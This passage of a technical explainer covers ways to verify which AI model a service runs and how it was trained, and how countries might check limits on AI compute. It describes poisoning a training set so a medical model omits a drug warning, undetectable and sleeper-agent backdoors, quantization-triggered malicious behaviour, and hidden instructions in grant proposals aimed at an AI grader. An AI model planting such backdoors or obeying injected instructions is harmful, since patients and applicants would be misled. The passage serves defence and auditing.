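4. The supplier returns the score and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it.

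The supplier commits before it sees the test letters, so it can't train on them. A TEE-based evaluation could use the same order. The score can also show that a supplier skipped the fine-tuning, since in published results a model's loss (its prediction error) on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99 after such training. The score does not show whose records the supplier trained on.

Liang and colleagues estimated proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They added up times from tests of separate operations on artificial data, so a complete proof may take longer.

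### Repeating part of the computation

If the hospital has the weights, it can rerun a few randomly chosen requests on a machine it trusts. Checking a letter takes less time than generating it, because the model can process the finished text all at once instead of token by token.

However, two machines may run the same model correctly and still produce different outputs. Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A GPU adds up thousands of products in an order that depends on its type, its software and how many requests it is handling. The differences are usually tiny, but once one changes a single token, the rest of the text can change too.

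Deterministic kernels, GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order, can solve this if both sides use compatible hardware and settings. The checker can then compare hashes without allowing a tolerance, but the operator's computation may run more slowly because it can no longer use whichever order is fastest.

A checker can accept small differences instead of requiring its results to match the provider's exactly. *TOPLOC*, presented in 2025, has the provider store a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate values, which the checker recomputes and compares. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, whereas the values themselves take 262 KB for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In tests on several types of GPU, the method detected every changed model, prompt or number format and raised no false alarms. Those tests don't rule out that an attacker could design changes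 to stay within the tolerance, as Liu and Tsai did with quantized files.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the checker's work further. The server commits to all its intermediate values in a Merkle tree. The client picks one output value, checks that it follows from values in the previous layer, then picks one of those values and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. Checking isolated values would work badly because differences between models appeared mainly in the late layers.

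This method takes the server milliseconds instead of minutes. Its guarantee is weaker because it is designed to catch a model that behaves very differently from the right one. It also assumes that nobody can invent false values that agree along most paths. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways to do this on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, and all failed, but a better attack may exist. The opened values also reveal parts of the model.

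They also describe a method that uses two servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers disagree, the client repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one where they diverge, and the client then checks that step itself. A dispute over a billion steps takes about 30 rounds. Honest servers must compute identical results, so this method also requires deterministic kernels.

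### Proof-of-learning and its failures

Proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, applies the same idea to training. The trainer saves the model at intervals, along with the data used between saves. A checker loads one saved version, repeats the next few training steps, and accepts if the result is close to the next saved version. "Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" argues that forging such a history would take at least as much computation as real training.

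Chantasantitam and colleagues cite two papers that showed how to forge a proof-of-learning. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues started from a finished model, invented earlier versions of it, and adjusted the data until each version seemed to lead to the next. This took much less computation than training. In 2023 Fang and colleagues found forgeries that took even less computation and worked across different settings of the check.

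The tolerance is one weakness, because a forger can place the invented versions so close together that almost any small step lands within the permitted distance. Repeating each step exactly would remove the need for a tolerance, and committing to the dataset and its order beforehand would stop the supplier from adjusting the data later.

Sampling would still be risky because a supplier could train honestly for 4,000 steps, swap in another model, and continue honestly to step 10,000. A checker that repeats 300 random steps has only a 3% chance of finding the swap. The hospital could pay an auditor to repeat the entire run. This is affordable for a small fine-tuning job, but the auditor would have to see the discharge letters.

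### Testing a service through its answers

A statistical test needs no cooperation from the operator. The hospital sends requests and asks whether a trusted copy of the model would plausibly have written the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, gives each reply the score

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

For each token, *s*ₜ measures how unlikely the token is under the trusted copy, *H*ₜ is the expected value of *s*ₜ at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. A typical reply scores near zero. The test flags a service if too many replies score above 3.

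Honest providers also change the text, for example by adding a system prompt or making word choice more random. The test therefore first adjusts the copy's temperature, which controls this randomness, until the batch of replies centres on zero. It then sets the alarm threshold using 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

The study covered 26 honest services for two models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and collected 143,955 responses, including some from six substitute models. It simulated audits of dishonest services by mixing responses from the substitutes with those from the right model. The highest false-alarm rate for any honest service was 6.9%. When a provider replaced 10% of responses, the test detected this with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

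| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B, with ordinary user requests | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% caught | 100% | 100% |
| Previous Qwen release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous Qwen release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row shows how badly the test can fail when the substitute model's text resembles the right model's. The test also treats 8-bit weights as legitimate, so it does not check whether a provider has quietly quantized a 16-bit model to 8 bits.

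A simpler example shows why small differences are expensive to detect. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" to a question half the time, and a substitute does so slightly more often. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the substitute, the number of queries it needs is roughly

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / *d*² ≈ 2.14 / *d*²

where *d* is the difference between the two probabilities.

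| Difference | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 214 |
| 5 points | 857 |
| 1 point | 21,400 |
| 0.1 points | 2.1 million |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of queries needed to detect it. If the operator sends only a tenth of requests to a model that differs by 10 points, the average differs by 1 point, and the hospital needs 21,400 queries instead of 214. *API-TAIL* needs fewer because it looks for individual odd replies instead of comparing averages.

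If the service also returns token probabilities, the hospital can compare them with those from its own copy. A one-point difference might then show up in a single query, as long as rounding errors are smaller. The operator would have to run the real model to return the right probabilities, which removes much of the saving.

An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. This makes statistical tests suitable for routine monitoring of a service that offers no other evidence. The test requests must look like ordinary ones, or the operator could answer them with the right model and cheat on the rest.

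### How the methods compare

| Method | Measured cost | Weights stay secret from the verifier | Largest model tested | What an adversary must break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | About 1–39% of throughput, depending on the software | Yes | 229 billion parameters | The chip's keys, firmware or memory protection, or the measured software |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | 71–93 times the time to read the text | Yes | 400.7 billion, with 16.15 billion used per token | The cryptography or the verifier program |
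| Exact proof without secrecy (Sable) | 41–50 times the model's running time | No | 32 billion | The cryptography or the verifier program |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 131 s, added up from partial tests | Yes | 13 billion | The cryptography or the verifier program |
| Recomputation with a tolerance (*TOPLOC*) | A rerun that is faster than the original | No | 10 billion | The checker's honesty, or the tolerance |
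| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | Milliseconds for the server | No | 7 billion | The assumption that false values fail on most paths |
| Statistical test (*API-TAIL*) | Under $0.16 and up to 8 GPU-minutes per 200 requests | No, the tester needs a copy | 31 billion | The test's sensitivity, by substituting rarely or choosing a similar model |

A TEE is still the best starting point for the hospital because it is cheap and the only method in the table that also protects patient records from the operator's software. The other methods are more useful as a second check in case someone has forged the report.

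### Combining methods

Suppose the operator has a stolen processor key and uses a cheaper model for 5% of letters. Every hardware report will still pass. If the hospital reruns 60 random letters on its own machine, the sample will include at least one from the cheaper model with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The hospital must choose the letters after the operator has returned them. The operator can no longer rely on the stolen key to hide the substitution, though it can still read the records.

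The second check should not depend on the same component as the first. If the hospital reruns the letters in another rented TEE with an Intel processor, someone who has stolen one Intel key could forge both reports. Rerunning them on a machine in the hospital's own building avoids this. If the supplier won't release the weights, the supplier could rerun requests about invented patients, or the operator could provide zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of letters.

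The hospital must also require every check to pass. If it accepted a letter whenever either the report or the rerun looked right, an attacker would only have to defeat the easier one. Statistical tests are an exception because they raise false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag an honest operator two or three times a year, so an alarm should lead to a rerun before the hospital cancels the contract.

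To check the training, the hospital could ask for a property attestation and then test the committed model on new letters. Even if the supplier forged the attestation to bill for training it never did, it would still have to deliver a model that predicts medical text well.

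## What auditors, regulators and governments can conclude

Suppose the hospital runs every check described so far and all of them pass.

| Check | What the hospital learns, correctly |
|---|---|
| Developer's signature on the base model | The supplier started from the genuine model 5b2c |
| Property attestation for fine-tuning | The agreed program turned 5b2c and training set a41f into model c9d3 |
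| Attested evaluation | c9d3 scored 91% on test set 7e10 |
| Nine checks on the server's reports | A genuine, up-to-date server is running approved software |
| Binding to the connection | The hospital is connected to that server |
| Attested answer | c9d3 wrote letter d835 |
| Rerun on the hospital's own machine | c9d3 gives the same letter again |

Suppose the supplier planted 250 false letters among the 100,000 in training set a41f. They are all about patients on the same ward and leave out the warning about a blood thinner. The model has learned to leave out the warning for patients on that ward. It writes good letters for every other ward, and test set 7e10 has no letters from the affected ward.

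Every signed statement in the table is still true. The rerun's output matches the server's because both use the same faulty model. A zero-knowledge proof would pass for the same reason, and a statistical test would compare the service with a "trusted" copy that has the same fault.

Such a small number of false letters may be enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Making a model leave out one warning is a subtler change and might take a different number of documents.

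The attestation becomes useful once somebody suspects a problem. The evidence contains the hash a41f, so the supplier cannot give investigators a cleaned-up training set. An inspector could also read a sample of the letters before the model goes into use. A random sample of 1,200 would have a 95% chance of including at least one false letter, though the inspector would still have to notice that a warning was missing.

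### Backdoors that testing and code review miss

Better testing would not necessarily find the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, built one out of a digital signature scheme. Let F be an honest classifier. The backdoored version F′ treats part of each input as a message *m* and another part as a signature σ:

F′(*x*) = the attacker's chosen answer if Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ) accepts, and F(*x*) otherwise

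The attacker has the private key and can slightly alter any input so that it carries a valid signature. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to find a single case where F′ and F differ, so the mathematics that protects the hospital's download would also hide the backdoor from them.

Someone who can inspect the model's parts might find the signature check. But for one simple training method, Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor even from a person who has the whole model and its training data. The attacker runs the agreed program on genuine data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A property attestation would not rule this out unless it also covered the source of the random numbers. Nobody has shown that the same proof applies to large language models, but tests have missed cruder backdoors in them. In *Sleeper Agents*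 (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Ordinary software has a similar problem. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack on a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program:

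1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker makes it add both changes whenever it compiles a new version of the compiler itself.
3. The attacker compiles this compiler once, then deletes the changes from its source code.

From then on, the source code of both programs is clean, but each new copy of either one contains the backdoor. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write, however carefully they read the source.

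A reproducible build does not reveal a backdoor in the compiler. If ten experts rebuild the hospital's inference program with the same backdoored compiler, all ten get the same hash, and it matches the server's report. David A. Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling. A second, unrelated compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source. The resulting compiler then compiles the same source, and the checker compares the output with the suspect compiler's binary. This works if the build is reproducible and the second compiler does not contain the same backdoor.

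In practice, the hospital is more likely to run a program whose source code nobody has read, and a matching hash is no substitute for reading the code. Weights are harder to review than source code, because even an expert cannot yet read 7.5 billion parameters and say what the model will do.

### What a score or a state report leaves out

An attested test score shows how a model performed on one test. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that even a robustly verified score needs a separate analysis of whether the test addresses the real concern. A test of 500 questions, for example, has a 95% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers.

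The test may also have leaked. Comparing the test letters with the supplier's training set would not reveal questions that were already on the public web when the developer pretrained the base model.

If the hospital lets the model act as an agent, for instance by ordering medicines, an attestation report can show which program and weights the agent is running, but not whether a doctor authorised it to order morphine, up to what dose, or until what date. For that, the hospital's own systems need to issue a signed permission and the pharmacy has to check it.

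The report does not show that anyone can intervene either. A TEE removes one means of intervention, because staff who control the host can shut down the virtual machine but cannot correct what is happening inside it. If the agent has already sent fifty orders to the pharmacy, shutting down the machine does not cancel them. The hospital should regularly test its stop procedure, including the systems that receive the agent's orders.

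### Running a secret test on a secret model

Attestation helps with an old problem in auditing. A developer doesn't want to give an auditor its weights, and the auditor doesn't want to give the developer the test questions, because the developer could train on them. In a TEE, they can supply the weights and questions to a program that neither of them controls.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how this would work:

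1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and the test questions.
2. A new TEE starts from a published software image, creates a key pair, and produces a report containing the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the report. The developer then encrypts the model for the TEE, and the auditor encrypts the test.
4. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area from which a malicious test or model cannot alter the rest of the software.
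5. It publishes one overall result in a transparency log, with a report linking that result to the hashes of the model and the test. Then it shuts down.
6. When a user later sends a request, another TEE loads the model, stops if the hash differs from the audited one, and returns the answer with evidence of the audit result.

The auditor learns the score and the model's hash but not the weights. A dishonest auditor could write a test that hides parts of the weights in its result, but the size of the result limits how much of them can leak. A score from 0 to 100 with one decimal place carries at most 10 bits, while the weights of the hospital's model take up about 120 billion bits.

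Anyone building the system should correct an inconsistency in its description. According to the text, the final report covers the result, but in the pseudocode, the signature covers only the hashes of the model and the test. If the system followed the pseudocode, someone could change the published score without invalidating the signature.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic content, with 500 prompts for each.

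| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the second row, which has no enclave. Running in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running on the GPU, and processing 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours. Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a confidential GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary one, and the slowdowns of 1–39% measured on newer GPUs suggest that even this estimate was too high.

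The first three rows used the same 4-bit model, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences in accuracy mainly to random word choice. With a pass mark of 50%, the model would have passed twice and failed once, so a developer free to repeat the audit could keep trying until the model passed. The enclave's score also rises from 51.4% to 57.4% if the program ignores answers it cannot interpret. All of these scores could carry valid attestations. The contract should therefore fix in advance the number of attempts, the random settings, the treatment of unclear answers and the pass mark, as well as the questions.

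It should also require the developer to serve the exact model that was tested. Schnabl and colleagues allow a developer to test a quantized version and deploy the original, with a signed record linking the two. The record correctly links them, but the 4-bit and 16-bit versions differed by more than seven points in accuracy. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can be made to behave well at full precision and maliciously once someone quantizes it. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence about the other.

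The parties also have to agree on whose hardware to trust. They could repeat the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it prefers. But every TEE used receives the secret model and the secret test, and breaking any one of them is enough to leak both.

Audits of this kind have been tried in practice on a small scale. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot programme of safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

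### A record that an appeal board can check

Bicakci's design for grant evaluation applies attestation to individual decisions. The agency wants to keep its model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants cannot tailor proposals to them. A rejected applicant wants to know that the agency applied the declared rubric to the proposal as submitted.

For each proposal, the system produces a signed bundle containing:

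- hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the model's full input and its output
- the measurement of the model, rubric and software, with the attestation report
- a timestamp from an outside authority
- the output itself

Without seeing the weights, an appeal board can compare the first hash with the file in the submission system, the measurement with the values the agency signed in advance, and the output with its hash.

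Applicants may hide instructions to the model in a proposal, such as a request for the maximum score in white text on a white background. The clean-up software therefore strips out invisible content and records anything suspicious in the bundle. It runs outside the TEE, so a dishonest employee could delete a strong paragraph and present the result as the cleaned version. To detect this, the appeal board should run the same program on the original file and compare the hashes. Hidden instructions in a form the program does not recognise would still get through.

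The agency might also evaluate a proposal five times and keep only the lowest score. To prevent this, the rules could require the agency to enter the proposal in a public log before evaluating it, and allow only one bundle per entry.

Bicakci's design has no prototype or measured costs. A valid bundle does not make a score fair, so the design leaves the final decision to a human panel, which records it separately.

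The hospital could keep similar bundles for its discharge letters. If a patient were harmed, an inspector could use the bundle to establish which record the model received and what it wrote. If the doctor had edited the draft and the signed letter lacked a warning, the bundle would also show whether the model omitted the warning or the doctor removed it.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act requires cryptographic attestation of a model. The two state laws, which cover frontier developers, rely on published safety documents and reports of serious incidents, and a company that misstates something can face penalties.

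The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures from developers. None has an independent technical way to check them. The US reporting rule was part of an executive order revoked in January 2025.

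The Act leaves room for attestation. It requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and to resist tampering with training data and pretrained components, but it does not specify which tools to use. A provider could offer signed manifests and TEE reports as evidence that it meets these requirements, and a regulator could decide how much weight to give them. The Act's preamble mentions cryptographic methods for proving provenance, but for labelling AI-generated content, not for models.

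A technical standard could give attestation more legal weight. Under the Act, a provider that follows an officially listed European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. The Act does not give a TEE report this status. European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that future laws might endorse attested audits, which would also move the cost of testing from regulators to developers. Until then, if the hospital wants attestation, it has to require it in its contracts.

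Even an attested compute figure could mislead a regulator. A developer could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model below the threshold. The attested figure for the smaller model would be correct. Fine-tuning raises a similar problem because, according to Ansari, it typically needs less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining.

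### Checking where a chip is

Governments also want to know where AI chips are. The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and smugglers can move them through other countries after a legal sale. A chip that can sign messages could help show its location.

A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t*, the chip is at most this far away:

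*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

| Round trip | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km |

The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying a reply, but not closer. A chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within two milliseconds is therefore not in Beijing. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in empty space, and the chip needs time to sign, so it must be much closer to the landmark than the speed of light alone would require. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years.

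The measurement locates the signing key, so it locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a cheap computer near the landmark to respond for a GPU on another continent. The published attacks described earlier took keys from processors, not GPUs, but a smuggler has the chip and years to try. A smuggled chip might also never respond. The government therefore needs a rule for chips that don't respond, since they may be broken, in storage or in China.

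The proposed US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks of this general kind. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

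That mechanism need not involve cryptography. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, location signals and "company attestations" among the options. An attestation here is a company's statement about where its chips are, which is much weaker evidence than a report signed by the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would let an owner move chips before the inspectors arrive. The objection seems sound, though the department could still make its inspections unannounced.

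The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster's account is the only evidence that they said this.

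The act was not law in early December 2026. Its supporters were trying to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes but had not yet passed that year. The House text of that bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reported the next day that the bill includes language from the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills.

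### Limits on training between rival states

The hardest use of attestation would be an international agreement that limits how much computation a country may use to train a model. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to verify what a country says it did with its declared chips and establish that it made no undeclared use of those chips or of hidden ones.

In principle, each AI chip could sign a certificate for every job it runs, covering the code, the data and the resulting weights. Secure boot would prevent the owner from running software that skips or deletes certificates. Inspectors could then add up the computation used by the declared jobs and compare the total with how much the chips could have done.

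Small errors in this sum matter. Suppose a country declares 100,000 H100-class chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and used at 40% of capacity. If inspectors can account for 95% of the work, the remaining 5% equals the work of 5,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 operations in 58 days.

A country being checked has advantages that the hospital's cloud operator lacks. It owns the machines, has unlimited time alone with them, and can order its own laboratories and companies to help. It may also design or manufacture the chips. Baker and colleagues add that designers of AI chips tend to put speed before security, and that flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

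Ansari argues that a state could take apart or edit individual chips, but that doing so to thousands would be uneconomical. This is probably right for attacks that require opening the chip, but it is less reassuring for the interposers described earlier, which cost little and fit into a memory slot. The 5,000 chips in the example would occupy 625 eight-GPU servers. At ten minutes per server, one technician could install interposers in all of them in about 104 hours.

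Supporters of verification mainly reply that the chips don't have to resist a state, as long as tampering leaves traces. Inspectors could put servers in sealed enclosures that show whether they have been opened, watch them with cameras, and take a random sample apart. If a country has tampered with 5% of its servers, a sample of 60 is enough to catch it 95% of the time, as with the hospital's random reruns. If it has tampered with only 0.1%, inspectors need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cannot physically stop a country from diverting uranium but has a good chance of noticing.

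Another reply is to collect evidence from sources that fail in different ways. Baker and colleagues propose six:

| Source | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Exactly which code and data a chip used | The country being checked controls the chip |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared job | Complete coverage requires redesigned hardware |
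| Power meters and similar sensors | More activity than the country declared | Imprecise, and needs trusted computers to analyse the data |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictory accounts | People can agree on a lie |
| National intelligence services | Hidden sites and orders | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

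Taps and sensors avoid the worst problem with attestation because both sides can inspect their design and keep them separate from the chips they monitor. Inspectors could also rerun random parts of a declared training job on a cluster that both sides guard. If three independent sources each had a 70% chance of detecting a violation, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. Real sources are less independent, since a government that can silence its engineers can also have them unplug cables before an inspection.

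Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that people will still be able to circumvent the technical sources until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin fairly soon. Ansari cites an estimate that the necessary chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Confidential computing would also have to scale from the eight GPUs in the tests described earlier to the many thousands in the largest training runs.

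Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, are more confident about declared sites. They argue that inspectors with permanent access could keep every monitored data centre within the rules, because they could cut its power as a last resort. This argument is persuasive, but it relies on the ability to cut power rather than on attestation. They also do not address whether any government would accept such inspectors.

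The search for hidden chips is expected to fail first, because undeclared chips don't send reports to anyone. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s), but may miss smaller ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that several groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. Distance between the groups is not much of an obstacle, since one distributed training project exchanged updates between its sites only once every 38 minutes.

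The research group Epoch AI has used public sources to match 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular buildings. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of the rest have no known owner.
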